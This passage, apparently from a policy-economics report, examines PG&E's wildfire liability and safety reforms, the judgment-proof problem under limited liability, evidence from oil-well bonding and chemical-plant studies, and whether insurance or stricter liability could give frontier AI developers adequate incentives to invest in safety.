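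PG&E's old shareholders kept about a quarter of the company, even though the fire victims were not paid in full. Shareholders ordinarily get nothing until a bankrupt company has fully paid its creditors. The plan formally followed that order because the victims' representatives had agreed to accept $13.5 billion to settle all their claims. The trustee, Cathy Yanni, has said of the shortfall that "in bankruptcy, no one gets 100%." The old shareholders' stake was worth close to $5 billion when PG&E left bankruptcy in July 2020, at roughly $9 a share, which would have covered most of what the victims never received.

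The victims also faced a deadline in the negotiations. PG&E could join a new state fund for wildfire claims only if it resolved its bankruptcy by the end of June 2020. Without the fund, its shares, including the victims' own, would have been worth much less.

Insurers recovered a smaller share, about 55% of the $20 billion they claimed, but they received it in cash and much sooner. Some had sold their claims to hedge funds at a discount. The trust also sued former PG&E directors and executives for failing in their duties. The defendants settled in 2022 for $117 million, which their liability insurers paid.

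Even so, the old shareholders together lost more than $25 billion in market value. An investor who bought at $70 in 2017 and held on had shares worth less than $17 in August 2026, and had gone years without a dividend. Fear of a much smaller loss would be enough to justify a utility inspecting its towers. Today's shareholders are doing reasonably well. PG&E (2026) reports earnings of $1.06 a share for the first nine months of the year.

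Customers have paid as well. *PNNL's Burn Rate Wildfire and Energy Affordability* (2026), from a US government laboratory, calls wildfire a major driver of electricity prices. PG&E has asked the commission to let it charge customers about $1.59 billion for two later fires, Kincade in 2019 and Dixie in 2021. Lenders also charge the company more interest because they fear another disaster. An extra percentage point on $10 billion of borrowing would add $100 million a year, and much of that would end up on the bills of customers, who can't switch to a safer utility to avoid it.

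### Did PG&E become safer?

At first there was little sign that liability had made PG&E safer. The Kincade fire began while the company was still in bankruptcy. In September 2020, three months after its guilty pleas, the Zogg fire killed four people. The *Los Angeles Times* article "PG&E equipment suspected as cause of deadly Zogg fire" (2020) reported that PG&E had cut power in the general area but had left on the lines where the fire was thought to have started. The Dixie fire burned almost a million acres the next summer. When PG&E's probation ended in January 2022, Judge Alsup called the company "a continuing menace to California".

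PG&E was spending heavily by then, but not always well. It cleared trees far beyond the legal minimum, but inspectors found that it had not prioritized its most dangerous lines. It also cut power before windstorms, including to nearly a million homes and businesses in late October 2019. Shutoffs prevent fires, but people lose refrigerated food, business and sometimes the use of medical equipment. California's Supreme Court later ruled that customers could not sue PG&E over such shutoffs, even if it had needed them only because of poor maintenance. Because the company was liable for fires but not for these shutoffs, managers had a reason to use more of them than society would want.

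The largest improvement came from changing the settings on equipment PG&E already owned. When a branch touches a power line, a circuit breaker cuts the current, but at ordinary settings this can take long enough for sparks to start a fire. At "fast-trip" settings, the breaker cuts the power within a tenth of a second. PG&E tried these settings on about half of its high-risk lines in 2021 and extended them to the rest the next year.

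Warner, Callaway and Fowlie measured how well PG&E's precautions worked in *Dynamic Grid Management Technologies Reduce Wildfire Adaptation Costs* (2025). Wet weather could also reduce fires, making a simple before-and-after comparison misleading. They therefore trained a model on weather, terrain and fires from 2015 to 2019 to estimate how likely each circuit was to start a fire on a given day if PG&E took no special precautions. They then compared circuits and days with similar risk but different precautions.

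| Precaution | Fewer fires started by trees and branches | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-trip settings | 82% on high-risk days (range 67% to 90%) | Sudden outages |
| Extra tree clearing | 48% (range 3% to 73%) | The trees grow back |
| Power shutoff | Assumed to be 100% while the line is off | Long outages over large areas |
| Buried line | Assumed to be 100% | $4.3 million a mile in 2020, perhaps $2.8 million by 2026 |

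Warner and colleagues estimate that without these efforts, trees would have started 4.5 times as many fires in high-risk areas in 2022 and 2023. Fast-trip settings produced about 80% of the reduction.

Newer figures suggest the improvement has lasted. *PG&E's Annual Implementation Report for 2025 Wildfire Mitigation Plan* (2026) counts 57 fires started by the company's equipment in high-risk areas in 2025, the fewest since its records began in 2015 and about 58% below the average for 2019 to 2021. Only one reached ten acres, compared with 11 the year before. The company doesn't adjust these numbers for weather, and a single year's count of larger fires depends a lot on luck. But small fires are common enough to show a trend that agrees with the more careful study.

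PG&E attributes the recent decline mainly to fast-trip settings and shutoffs. It buried 334 miles of line in 2025, and at that pace it would need roughly another 25 years to reach its target of 10,000 miles. All its work to strengthen the grid that year, including the buried lines, reduced wildfire risk by 5.4%.

California's three large investor-owned utilities now spend about $9 billion a year on preventing wildfires, almost double the 2020 figure. The state's safety regulator, the Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety, still found 12 critical issues in PG&E's wildfire plan for 2026 to 2028, including how it presented its priorities (*Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety's Energy Safety Issues Revision Notice for PG&E's 2026-2028 Wildfire Mitigation Plan*). The office approved a revised plan in February 2026.

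It is hard to say how much of this progress liability caused. The bankruptcy surely got the attention of PG&E's managers. But the state also created a new safety regulator, required detailed prevention plans, and replaced a system in which the company largely decided for itself how much risk to tolerate. Engineers also had to develop the fast-trip programme, and they did not do so until several years after the fires, despite the threat of further liability.

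PG&E's bankruptcy in 2019 was a $30 billion warning to other utilities with the same kind of equipment, but it did discouragingly little to change their behaviour. Wara and colleagues found that most American electric utilities had taken no visible steps, even basic ones, until they caused a serious fire themselves. An Oregon jury found PacifiCorp grossly negligent for leaving its lines on during the windstorm of September 2020, and victims of the 2023 fire in Lahaina, Hawaii, say that Hawaiian Electric had no programme for shutting off power in dangerous weather. Some utilities may have thought the law would protect them, because outside California they are liable only if they were negligent.

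### A limit on what shareholders can lose

In July 2019, with PG&E in bankruptcy, California passed AB 1054. The law created a wildfire fund of about $21 billion to pay claims when a utility's equipment starts a fire. Shareholders of the three large utilities pay half, and customers pay the other half through a charge on their bills. The utility, or its insurer, pays the first $1 billion of claims in a year, and the fund pays the rest.

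The commission then decides whether the utility acted prudently. Shareholders have to repay the fund only if the utility did not, and their repayments over three years are capped at 20% of the equity they have invested in its power lines and related equipment. The cap does not apply if the utility lacks a current safety certificate or showed conscious disregard for people's safety. The commission also presumes that a utility with a certificate was prudent unless someone raises serious doubt.

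Suppose a utility has $20 billion of such equity, so its shareholders can owe at most $4 billion. A $500 million programme of firebreaks and faster detection would reduce the damage from a major fire from $30 billion to $10 billion. If there is a 5% chance of such a fire, the programme prevents an expected $1 billion of damage, twice its cost. But shareholders would owe $4 billion with or without the programme, because the damage exceeds the cap either way, so liability gives the utility no reason to fund it.

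The cap does less to discourage precautions that stop fires from starting, because small and large fires start the same way. If the programme instead reduced the chance of a fire from 5% to 2%, it would save shareholders up to $120 million. That is less than the programme costs, but customers pay for most approved safety work, so shareholders might still favour it.

In exchange for the cap, a utility in California has to satisfy a safety regulator every year to keep its certificate. PG&E's largest improvement came after this arrangement began. This suggests that close supervision can improve safety a great deal even when liability is limited, though it doesn't show that the cap itself made the company safer.

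### The Eaton fire and the fight over reform

The fund also makes each utility's shareholders depend on the conduct of the other utilities. In January 2025 the Eaton fire killed 19 people and destroyed thousands of buildings in Altadena, near Los Angeles, and victims blamed Southern California Edison's equipment. Kuang's *Add $18 billion to California wildfire recovery fund* explains that their claims were soon running down the fund. The cap on shareholders' losses lasts only as long as the fund has money, so a fire unconnected to PG&E left its investors more exposed.

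Lawmakers responded in September 2025 with SB 254. According to the California State Assembly, the law adds an $18 billion account, funded half by shareholders and half by customers, whose contributions start in 2036. It also removes shareholders' usual profit on the first $6 billion that the utilities spend on fire-prevention equipment, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California enacts new electric transmission financing programs* (2025).

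The utilities wanted more relief, and in August 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom proposed to reduce what they pay after fires, partly by restricting insurers' right to recover their costs from the utility. *Newsom makes last-minute push for California utilities to pay less for wildfires* (Kuang and Sumagaysay, 2026) reports that insurers launched an advertising campaign against a "utility bailout", while survivors feared they would not recover their full losses. The utilities were in no immediate financial danger, and their profits had risen in 2025. But Californians already paid the second-highest electricity prices in the country, and Newsom's office worried that more expensive borrowing would raise those prices further.

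Legislative leaders rejected the main limits on liability. Their compromise, SB 492, would bar bonuses for senior executives if their utility started a fire that damaged or destroyed 500 or more buildings, and would stop insurers from selling their claims to hedge funds. When it emerged, PG&E's shares fell by as much as 21% in a morning (Good and Hering, 2026, *California utility stocks slide on wildfire legislation*). With about 2.2 billion shares, the company lost more than $7 billion in market value. Investors evidently still expect shareholders to bear a good part of the cost of future fires, despite the cap.

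Newsom called the bill real progress for survivors but wanted lawmakers to ensure that fire victims "are never again turned into unsecured creditors" (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom statement on compromise to address wildfire risk*, 2026). PG&E's chief executive, Patti Poppe, said in October that the company's credit rating was "a major issue that must be solved" (DiGangi, *PG&E needs wildfire policy reform to manage tail risk, CEO says*, 2026). The dispute is largely over who should pay for the next fire, and much less over how to prevent it.

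### Too little investment, or the wrong rules?

Many survivors and consumer advocates blame the companies. Baratta (2026), in *Wildfire Survivors Push Back Against Newsom-Led Utility Bailout*, accuses the utilities of repeatedly trying to "shift the cost of their own incompetence to ratepayers". On this view, PG&E took customers' money, skimped on upkeep and paid dividends, and a cap on liability would reward it for doing so. San Bruno and the Camp fire are strong evidence that PG&E did behave this way. It left a tower unclimbed for 17 years, which regulators had not told it to do.

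Others think regulators deserve much of the blame. San Diego Gas & Electric began tougher inspections and planned shutoffs after its fires in 2007. The commission approved that programme in 2012 but declined to hold PG&E and Edison to the same standards, because it thought San Diego's danger was unique. The commission's pricing rules also reward utilities more for new construction than for repairs. And utilities have to serve towns that other people decided to build in dangerous places.

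That reward still matters now that everyone takes fires seriously. Warner and colleagues cite research showing that regulators often allow utilities a return on shareholders' money one to five percentage points higher than investors require. If burying a mile of line costs $2.8 million and shareholders finance half, the excess is initially worth $14,000 to $70,000 a year to them. Fast-trip settings earn them almost nothing because they need so little capital. The study estimates that cheap measures of this kind could achieve as much as PG&E's plan to bury 10,000 miles of line, for about $30 billion less. Burying lines does remove nearly all the risk for decades, whereas fast-trip settings leave about 18% of it. But the profit PG&E earns from burying lines makes it a poor judge of which to choose.

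So the same pricing rules can explain both too little maintenance before the fires and too much expensive construction after them. Liability adds to the second problem because a utility that pays for fires but can charge customers for prevention has reason to push the number of fires towards zero, even where preventing the last few costs far more than the damage they would do.

Neither profit nor regulation fully explains why some utilities started fires and others didn't, though. During the Oregon windstorm of 2020, lines belonging to Lane Electric, a cooperative with no outside shareholders, started fires, as did PacifiCorp's. Portland General Electric, which has shareholders and regulated prices, switched off power and started none. The companies that prevented fires seem to have been those whose managers believed a disaster could happen to them. PG&E's managers failed to believe this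 despite strong financial reasons to, and they were responsible for that mistake even though price regulation reduced its financial cost.

### Is an AI developer anything like PG&E?

PG&E is a monopoly with regulated prices, which should have made safety easier to afford. It could charge customers for careful maintenance without losing them to a rival, whereas a frontier AI developer has to worry about competitors. But an AI developer can spend money on safety without a regulatory commission's approval, and it earns no guaranteed profit for choosing the most expensive precaution. It also has more to lose from an accident that frightens customers, because its customers can leave and PG&E's mostly could not.

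Wildfire is also much better understood than AI catastrophe. Before PG&E adopted fast-trip settings, which cut power quickly when a line faults, its lines started more than a hundred fires a year in high-risk areas, nearly all of them small. Researchers could count them, compare similar lines, and find that one precaution worked better than another. AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes or of the minor incidents that usually precede them. They could start to build such a record from failed safeguards and dangerous behaviour in tests, but nobody knows yet whether these predict disasters as well as small fires predict large ones.

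Investigators traced the Camp fire to a hook on a PG&E power line, so homeowners knew whom to sue, and under California law they did not have to prove carelessness. They still recovered only about 71% of their awards, because even PG&E could not easily pay for all the damage it caused. The victim of an AI-assisted fraud, by contrast, may never learn which model the criminals used.

An AI developer can change or withdraw its product more easily than a utility can. PG&E has 25,000 miles of overhead line in high-risk areas and is legally required to keep serving the people who live there. It needed about a year to extend fast-trip settings from half of its high-risk lines to all of them. A developer can change or withdraw a model everywhere at once, as Anthropic did in June 2026, provided the model is still on the developer's own computers. A safeguard that works can therefore reach every user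 in a day.

California could not let its largest utility stop supplying electricity, and within six months of the bankruptcy filing it had created a fund that limited shareholders' future losses. If hospitals, banks and the armed forces come to depend on a few AI models, a government may feel the same pressure to keep their developer in business after an accident. Investors who expect such a rescue have less reason to pay for precautions now. California at least made its utilities earn a safety certificate in return. A government that waits until after an AI disaster to set its terms may have much less time to decide what the certificate should require.

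## What happens when the harm exceeds what the company can lose?

PG&E's fire victims ended up $5.6 billion short, and because of limited liability the company's shareholders did not have to make up the difference. If an accident does harm *H* and the company is worth *V*, the most that shareholders can lose on their investment is the smaller of the two:

$$\min(H, V)$$

Harm beyond the company's value, *V*, gives shareholders no additional reason to take care. If the company is worth $1 trillion, they have as much to lose from an accident that does $1 trillion of damage as from one that does $50 trillion.

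Suppose a company worth $1 trillion builds frontier models, and one of them could cause a catastrophe that costs other people $5 trillion. An $8 billion safety programme would cut the chance of this from 1% to 0.5%. That would save society $25 billion in expectation, about three times what the programme costs. But shareholders can lose at most $1 trillion, so the programme would save them only $5 billion in expectation, and a board that cared only about the share price would refuse it. The board would accept if the programme cost $4 billion. If the company were worth $20 billion, the programme would save shareholders just $0.1 billion, and the board would refuse at either price.

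| Value of the company | Society's expected saving | Shareholders' expected saving | At a cost of $8 billion | At a cost of $4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $25 billion | $0.1 billion | Refuse | Refuse |
| $1 trillion | $25 billion | $5 billion | Refuse | Accept |
| $1.75 trillion (Anthropic after its first day of trading) | $25 billion | $8.75 billion | Accept | Accept |
| $5 trillion | $25 billion | $25 billion | Accept | Accept |

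Lawsuits, fines and lost customers can't cost a company more than it is worth. If a catastrophe would already bankrupt the developer, tougher courts or larger fines give its shareholders no further reason to prevent it.

The limit on what shareholders can lose, like the cap on what California's utilities owe after a fire, most weakens the incentive to fund precautions that limit the damage. If a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening, an emergency system that reduced its cost from $5 trillion to $2 trillion would save society an expected $30 billion. It would save shareholders nothing, because both amounts exceed what the company can lose.

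### The judgment-proof problem

A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay in full for the harm it may cause. The simplest example in Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) is someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person will treat the accident like one that does $30,000 of harm, because the penalty is the same.

Under strict liability, a company that could pay for all the harm it caused would minimize the cost of care plus the expected harm, as society wants. In Shavell's model, an injurer who has only *V* to lose, and doesn't mind risk for its own sake, will minimize this instead:

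$$x + p(x) \times V$$

Here *x* is the amount of care and *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident. If *H* is five times *V*, as for the $1 trillion developer, the last dollar the injurer is willing to spend on care prevents five dollars of harm to other people. Care falls as *V* falls, and an injurer with very little to lose takes none.

Shavell distinguishes this from a problem that more care can't fix, which is that a company may do something it shouldn't do at all. For example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage. A developer faces the same choice each time it considers a more dangerous kind of model. If releasing the model would earn $20 billion and carry a 1% chance of the $5 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm is $50 billion. Shareholders of the $1 trillion company expect to lose only $10 billion,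 so on average they come out $10 billion ahead while society, leaving aside what customers gain, is $30 billion worse off. Shavell points out that safety regulation doesn't solve this problem, since a company that passes every required test still doesn't pay for the risk that remains.

He also found that the shortage of care is less severe under negligence than under strict liability, because a careful company escapes liability. If the $1 trillion developer skips the $8 billion programme, it has a 1% chance of losing everything, an expected loss of $10 billion. If it runs the programme and a court accepts that as careful enough, it owes no damages. It therefore pays for the programme under negligence, though it would refuse to under strict liability.

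This advantage could easily disappear. The programme would prevent only half of such catastrophes, so if victims have to prove causation, as they normally do, the expected loss from skipping it drops back to $5 billion. A catastrophe of this size would also probably ruin the developer even if no court found it careless, because customers and regulators would act before the verdict.

Shavell assumed that care takes effort rather than money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* shows that when care costs money, strict liability can produce more care than negligence. If a company goes bankrupt, the money it spent on precautions would have gone to its victims anyway, so precautions cost shareholders a little less. But Trout notes that this matters less when accidents are rarer. With the $8 billion programme in place, the developer would fail in only 0.5% of cases, so the programme still costs its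 shareholders $7.96 billion.

A judgment-proof company has little reason to buy liability insurance, either. If the person with $30,000 bought full cover, 70% of the premium would go toward covering the $70,000 they would never have to pay without insurance. This is one argument for requiring such companies to buy insurance, as Texas did with its oil drillers.

### What a trillion-dollar valuation changes

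A high valuation makes the shareholder case for safety much stronger because shareholders have more to lose, though they can't lose more than the company is worth. If an accident would do $500 billion of harm, a $1 trillion company could bear all of it, so its shareholders gain as much from prevention as society does. A $20 billion company would bear only 4% of the harm.

Trout, using figures from early 2025, valued Anthropic at about $60 billion. A half-percentage-point reduction in the chance of a catastrophe that would destroy the company was then worth $300 million to its shareholders. With the company now valued at $1.75 trillion, the same reduction is worth $8.75 billion, 29 times as much. If a safety programme achieved this reduction for $1 billion, a board judging by shareholder value would have been right to refuse it in 2025 but would be wrong to refuse it now.

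This works only for precautions with a fixed price. Delay tends to cost a more valuable company more. If holding back a model costs shareholders 1% of the company's value and makes ruin half a percentage point less likely, they lose by waiting whether the company is worth $20 billion or $20 trillion. The danger may also grow with the valuation, since investors pay more for a developer with more capable models.

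Market value is also a poor guide to what victims could collect, because it depends on future profits that a catastrophe may destroy. Shareholders lose the same $1 trillion whether customers leave or a court awards it to victims, but victims receive nothing from the value lost when customers leave. A developer worth $1 trillion might have $100 billion in cash and little else that anyone would buy. If its model does $500 billion of harm, the government withdraws its models, customers leave and the shares become worthless, the company can pay only 20 cents for each dollar of harm, even though its market value was once twice the harm.

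Kelli Norfleet, a bankruptcy lawyer at Haynes Boone, said when asked about oilfield pollution, "If the money is gone, the money is gone" (Haynes Boone's *A Small Oil Company Polluted Midland’s Water Reserve* (2026)). PG&E's victims took half their settlement in shares, which recovered because Californians still needed electricity. An AI developer's victims could also take shares, but the value of those shares would depend on customers continuing to buy the model that caused the harm.

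### Evidence from oil wells and chemical plants

Texas has thousands of small oil and gas companies, many with just a few wells. An old well can contaminate groundwater if it isn't plugged, and a company that goes bankrupt before plugging its wells leaves the job to the state. In 2001 Texas passed a law that required every operator to post a bond, a form of insurance against environmental costs the operator couldn't pay. Boomhower (2019) used the law in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* to measure how companies behave when bankruptcy protects them less.

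The bond requirement took effect for each operator when it renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The regulator had assigned the renewal months long before, and operators could not change them. Boomhower could therefore compare, in any month, the output of companies that already needed a bond with that of similar companies that did not yet need one. For environmental damage, he compared the years before and after the law.

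In the year the rule took effect, an extra five to seven of every hundred operators left the industry, on top of about ten who would have left anyway. The smallest were the likeliest to go. Among the smallest fifth, 28% left that year, up from 17% the year before, while the rate among the largest fifth stayed at 7%. Boomhower, in *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow*, reports these changes:

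| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Oil and gas output of the smallest 80% of companies | Down 5% |
| Unplugged wells abandoned by departing companies, per lease | Down 65% |
| Violations of water-protection rules, per lease | Down about 25% |
| Blowouts (uncontrolled releases from a well), per active drilling rig | Down 69%, or 51% when compared with Louisiana |

Both of Shavell's problems appear here. Some companies had been drilling only because they would never have to pay for the mess, and they stopped after the law passed. Larger companies with better records took over most of their production. *Risky business* (American Economic Association, 2019) reports that small drillers broke the water rules less often after the change, while large drillers, who had always had plenty to lose, hardly changed their behavior.

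The blowout figure is the least certain because Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to individual companies. The law raised the most a driller could lose, but it also led insurers to charge risky drillers more. Some of the improvement may therefore come from insurers' scrutiny rather than drillers' fear of losing their own money.

The bonds did not end the problem. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that Texas still had nearly 8,900 wells whose owners were bankrupt or no longer existed, and that brine had burst from at least eight of them since October 2024. A company with a lot to lose can also sell its liabilities to one that has little. In *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman followed hundreds of thousands of well transfers between 1992 and 2023. Wells with low revenue were especially likely to pass to companies with lower revenue. After the transfer,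 these wells produced about as much as similar wells, but their new owners were less likely to plug them.

A parent company can get similar protection by putting its riskiest work in a subsidiary. Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, studied a 1998 US Supreme Court decision, *United States v. Bestfoods*, that strengthened this protection. Under the federal law on toxic waste sites, some regional courts had made a parent pay for a bankrupt subsidiary's clean-up if it controlled the subsidiary, or merely could have. Other courts made the parent pay only if it had abused the corporate form, for example through fraud. The Supreme Court rejected the broader tests, so parents nationwide generally did not have to pay unless they had run the polluting site themselves or abused the corporate form.

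The decision changed the law for about half of the plants in the study and barely changed it for the rest. Akey and Appel compared the two groups from 1994 to 2003 in a sample of 6,953 parent companies, controlling for each plant's parent and the chemicals it used. Where parents gained protection, plants released 5% to 9% more toxic waste into the ground over the next five years. They also made 15% to 17% fewer changes to their production processes to reduce pollution. Akey and Appel found no change in output or employment, so higher production does not explain the extra pollution.

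The increase was concentrated in subsidiaries that were closer to insolvency. This strongly supports the ceiling, because a parent's protection matters only when the subsidiary can't pay. Investors seem to have understood what the decision was worth, since shares in the parents most exposed to it rose about 1% more than expected around the time the court heard the case.

An increase of 5% to 9% is modest, though, and most plants evidently had other reasons to control their waste. Other federal rules still applied while they were operating. Both studies also concern familiar hazards that companies knew how to reduce. They show that real companies take less care when their losses are limited, which is the mechanism that matters for AI, but not how much less care a trillion-dollar developer would take to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened.

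### Could frontier developers pay?

Trout asked in 2025 which developers could survive an unexpected bill of $20 billion, about the most he thinks commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft clearly could, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Smaller startups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. OpenAI and Anthropic lacked the cash but might have been able to raise it from investors who had not been scared off.

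Anthropic would now pass this test easily. Its annualized revenue was about $2 billion when Trout wrote. By late May 2026 it had reached $47 billion, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026). Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as showing that the company has $131 billion on hand.

Victims of a larger accident would have to share that money with other creditors. Anthropic has promised to spend $750 billion on computing power, and suppliers could claim compensation if it broke those contracts. If victims and suppliers were each owed $300 billion and ranked equally, $131 billion would pay both about 22 cents on the dollar. Victims also generally can't seize equipment that a developer rents, and some of the most valuable equipment may be rented. Augment, an investor marketplace, described a reported $36 billion deal in which a separate company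 would buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic.

Raising new money after a disaster could be difficult too. Before the share sale, PitchBook calculated that Anthropic had used $126.8 billion of capital without yet generating cash overall. Amazon and Google were its largest investors and also its largest sources of revenue, so if a catastrophe frightened them, Anthropic could lose funding and sales at once.

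For the largest companies, compensation depends largely on whether victims can reach the parent's assets. Trout's conclusion about Alphabet or Microsoft is right if the parent itself is liable. If a thinly funded subsidiary had developed the model and the courts respected the separation, the parent's hundreds of billions might be out of reach, as parent companies' assets were for many toxic sites after *Bestfoods*. Trout considered xAI less likely to default partly because Elon Musk backed it, but limited liability protects a shareholder's other wealth, however rich the shareholder is.

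Trout was surprised to conclude that inability to pay is not the main reason developers take too little care. He expects overconfident founders and the race for market share to matter more. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash, or even $80 billion, in case of an accident. He also complains that the standard model ignores future profits, which a company would not want to lose.

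Trout is probably right about a $20 billion accident. But holding more cash would mainly help victims get paid. It would barely change what shareholders of a trillion-dollar company stand to lose, so their indifference to it would be weak evidence about the ceiling. *V*, measured by market value, already includes the future profits that Trout misses, and a $5 trillion catastrophe would still far exceed Anthropic's *V*. His test only covers harms up to the amount insurers could cover, and the ceiling matters most for larger ones.

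### Would a government let the company fail?

Shareholders may not even expect to lose all of *V*. Governments struggle to convince people that they won't rescue an important company or help disaster victims. Trout uses the established term "charity hazard" for the resulting temptation to take less care. He thinks that charity hazard in AI requires a catastrophe large enough to force an emergency response and an industry that the government considers too important to lose. He regards the first condition as met until experts can rule out more of the risks they warn of, and the second as increasingly likely.

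A fairly small chance of rescue can change a close decision. The $1 trillion developer accepted the $4 billion programme because it saved shareholders $5 billion. If they expect to keep a quarter of the company's value after a catastrophe, they have only $750 billion to lose, and the saving falls to $3.75 billion. The board now refuses. (PG&E's old shareholders kept about a quarter of their company, though at a much lower share price.)

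The government might rescue a company indirectly, by paying to contain the damage, compensating victims itself, or offering cheap loans and contracts to help the industry recover. After the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill in 2010, BP and its partners relied on the government's emergency services, but Trout's brief review suggests that they received little charity in the end. Politicians may prefer to make a company pay when it is obviously to blame.

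A government could also take over the company, keep its systems running for everyone who depends on them, and leave the old shares worthless. Investors who expected this would have as much reason to be careful as if no rescue were coming. The risk of a public backlash also gives them reason to be careful. Trout observes that the more a government wants to restrict an industry, the less likely it is to rescue it. Nobody has measured what AI investors expect. An investor could reasonably believe that a cyberattack would bring restrictions and that a collapse of essential services would bring a rescue, and so worry less about the collapse even if it did more harm.

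### When a company has little left to lose

As a company approaches failure, *V* shrinks and so does the ceiling. For example, a struggling developer might be worth $20 billion if its next model succeeds and nothing if it doesn't. If it spends six more months on testing, it has a 10% chance of reaching the market before its money runs out, so its shares are worth $2 billion. If it releases the model now, it has a 40% chance of success but a 5% chance of a catastrophe that would do $500 billion of harm and destroy the company.

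Immediate release makes the shares worth about $7.6 billion. The danger of catastrophe lowers their value by only $0.4 billion, while the public bears an expected loss of $25 billion. Shareholders would want to release at once, and a harm ten times larger would make little difference to them.

Real companies don't always behave this way. Akey and Appel cite several studies that found companies in trouble taking more risks and several that did not. In their own data, pollution rose mainly at plants whose parent companies were close to financial distress or already faced environmental liabilities. They suggest that these companies skipped pollution controls to save money for more urgent needs. A developer that is short of cash might cut its safety team for the same reason, even if no one there intended to take more risk.

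The effect also depends on what the company thinks is most likely to put it out of business. Trout draws on a model by Evans and Gilpatric in which companies want to survive as well as make money. A company that expects to fail because of weak profits has less reason to spend on safety, since the spending makes failure more likely. If the main threat is a huge legal bill, a company that wants to survive has more reason to take care. Trout adds that studies of companies with thin profit margins have found less safe products or more injuries at work.

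Anthropic is far from this position today. But it owes minimum payments on some of its computing contracts, so a sharp fall in revenue could quickly use up its cash. It would then have to decide how long to test its next model at a time when its shareholders had the least to lose from a mistake.

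## Can insurance or stricter liability restore the incentive?

Insurance can turn the risk of a distant accident into a yearly expense. The insurer charges an annual premium and promises to pay if the accident happens, and a developer that makes the accident less likely can ask for a lower premium. Managers have to budget for the premium now, even if they would have left the company long before any lawsuit ended.

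Insurance also gives the developer less reason to take care, because someone else will bear part of the loss. Economists call this moral hazard. To an insured developer, a precaution is worth

$$\Delta p \times (L - C) + \Delta P$$

where Δ*p* is the reduction in the chance of an accident, *L* is what the accident would cost the developer without insurance, *C* is the part the insurer would pay, and Δ*P* is the cut in the premium.

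The search for rare faults makes a $2 billion accident one percentage point less likely, so it is worth $20 million to an uninsured developer. If an insurer covers $1.5 billion of the loss and charges the same premium whatever the developer does, the search is worth only $5 million. If the insurer notices this work and cuts the premium by $15 million, the search is worth $20 million again.

So a well-informed insurer may only cancel out the moral hazard. Insurance improves on the original incentive when the developer could not have paid for the accident on its own, or when the insurer judges the danger better than the developer. If the managers think the search would lower the chance of an accident by only 0.2 percentage points, they would value it at $4 million without insurance, but at $16 million with insurance and the same $15 million premium cut.

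### What makes a risk insurable?

Insurers prefer to know the odds of a claim, have many clients who won't all claim at once, and know the most they could have to pay. Catastrophic AI harm meets all three conditions poorly.

Without a record of past losses, insurers charge heavily for uncertainty. Trout puts typical cyber insurance premiums at 0.05% to 0.5% of the maximum payout. After talking to insurers, he expects 6% to 10% for a few hundred million dollars of catastrophic AI cover, and doubts that the market would supply much more than $500 million. At 8%, a developer would pay $24 million a year for $300 million of cover. If the true chance of a claim were 1%, the premium would be eight times the expected payout, and shareholders would probably prefer to go without insurance.

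An insurer's costs are steadier when its clients' accidents are independent. Say it sells a thousand policies, each with a 1% chance of a $10 million claim in a given year. If the accidents are unrelated, the insurer expects about ten claims a year and will rarely face more than twenty, so it needs around $200 million in reserve. If all thousand clients rely on the same AI model and the same fault would hit them all, the insurer has a 1% chance each year of owing $10 billion. Its average cost is still $100 million a year, but it needs fifty times as much in reserve.

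Insurers also lack the capital to cover the largest catastrophes. Trout puts the surplus capital behind all American property and casualty insurance at about $1.1 trillion. His $20 billion limit on what insurers could cover for one company is 0.4% of the $5 trillion catastrophe in the earlier example. An insurer's losses are capped, as shareholders' are. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, points out that an insurer facing an extreme catastrophe would be judgment-proof too, so such a danger is unlikely to affect the premium.

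### Insurers are pulling back

In November 2025, three large American insurers, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley, were asking regulators to let them restrict claims arising from AI, according to TechRepublic's *Insurers Scale Back AI Coverage Amid Fears of Billion-Dollar Claims* (2025). WR Berkley's proposed wording would exclude claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, while AIG said it had no plans to apply its exclusions immediately (*The coverage gap*). Allen warns that insurers' withdrawal could hold back businesses that want to use AI (*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, 2026).

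By November 2026 the exclusions were spreading through general liability policies and errors-and-omissions policies, which cover professional mistakes (Lucas, 2026, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*). Many other policies don't mention AI. Rosanes (2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*) reports a warning that this silence could lead to disputed claims. Trout notes that courts tend to read ambiguous policies in the client's favour, so a business may be better off with a silent policy than a clear one.

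Specialist cover does exist. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, underwriters at Lloyd's of London back policies for losses from chatbot errors, and several start-ups help insurers price AI risk. But most companies have not bought a policy specifically for AI, Erin Kenneally says in Hinton's *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (2026). (Her company sells evidence about AI risk to underwriters, so she would like them to write more of these policies.)

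A policy with a large total limit may still pay little for one disaster, because policies also limit the payout per claim. In Trout's example, a data breach leads to 50 lawsuits under a policy with a $5 million per-claim limit, and the insurer owes $5 million altogether, not $5 million for each lawsuit. He also thinks existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure, which include much of what people fear from advanced AI.

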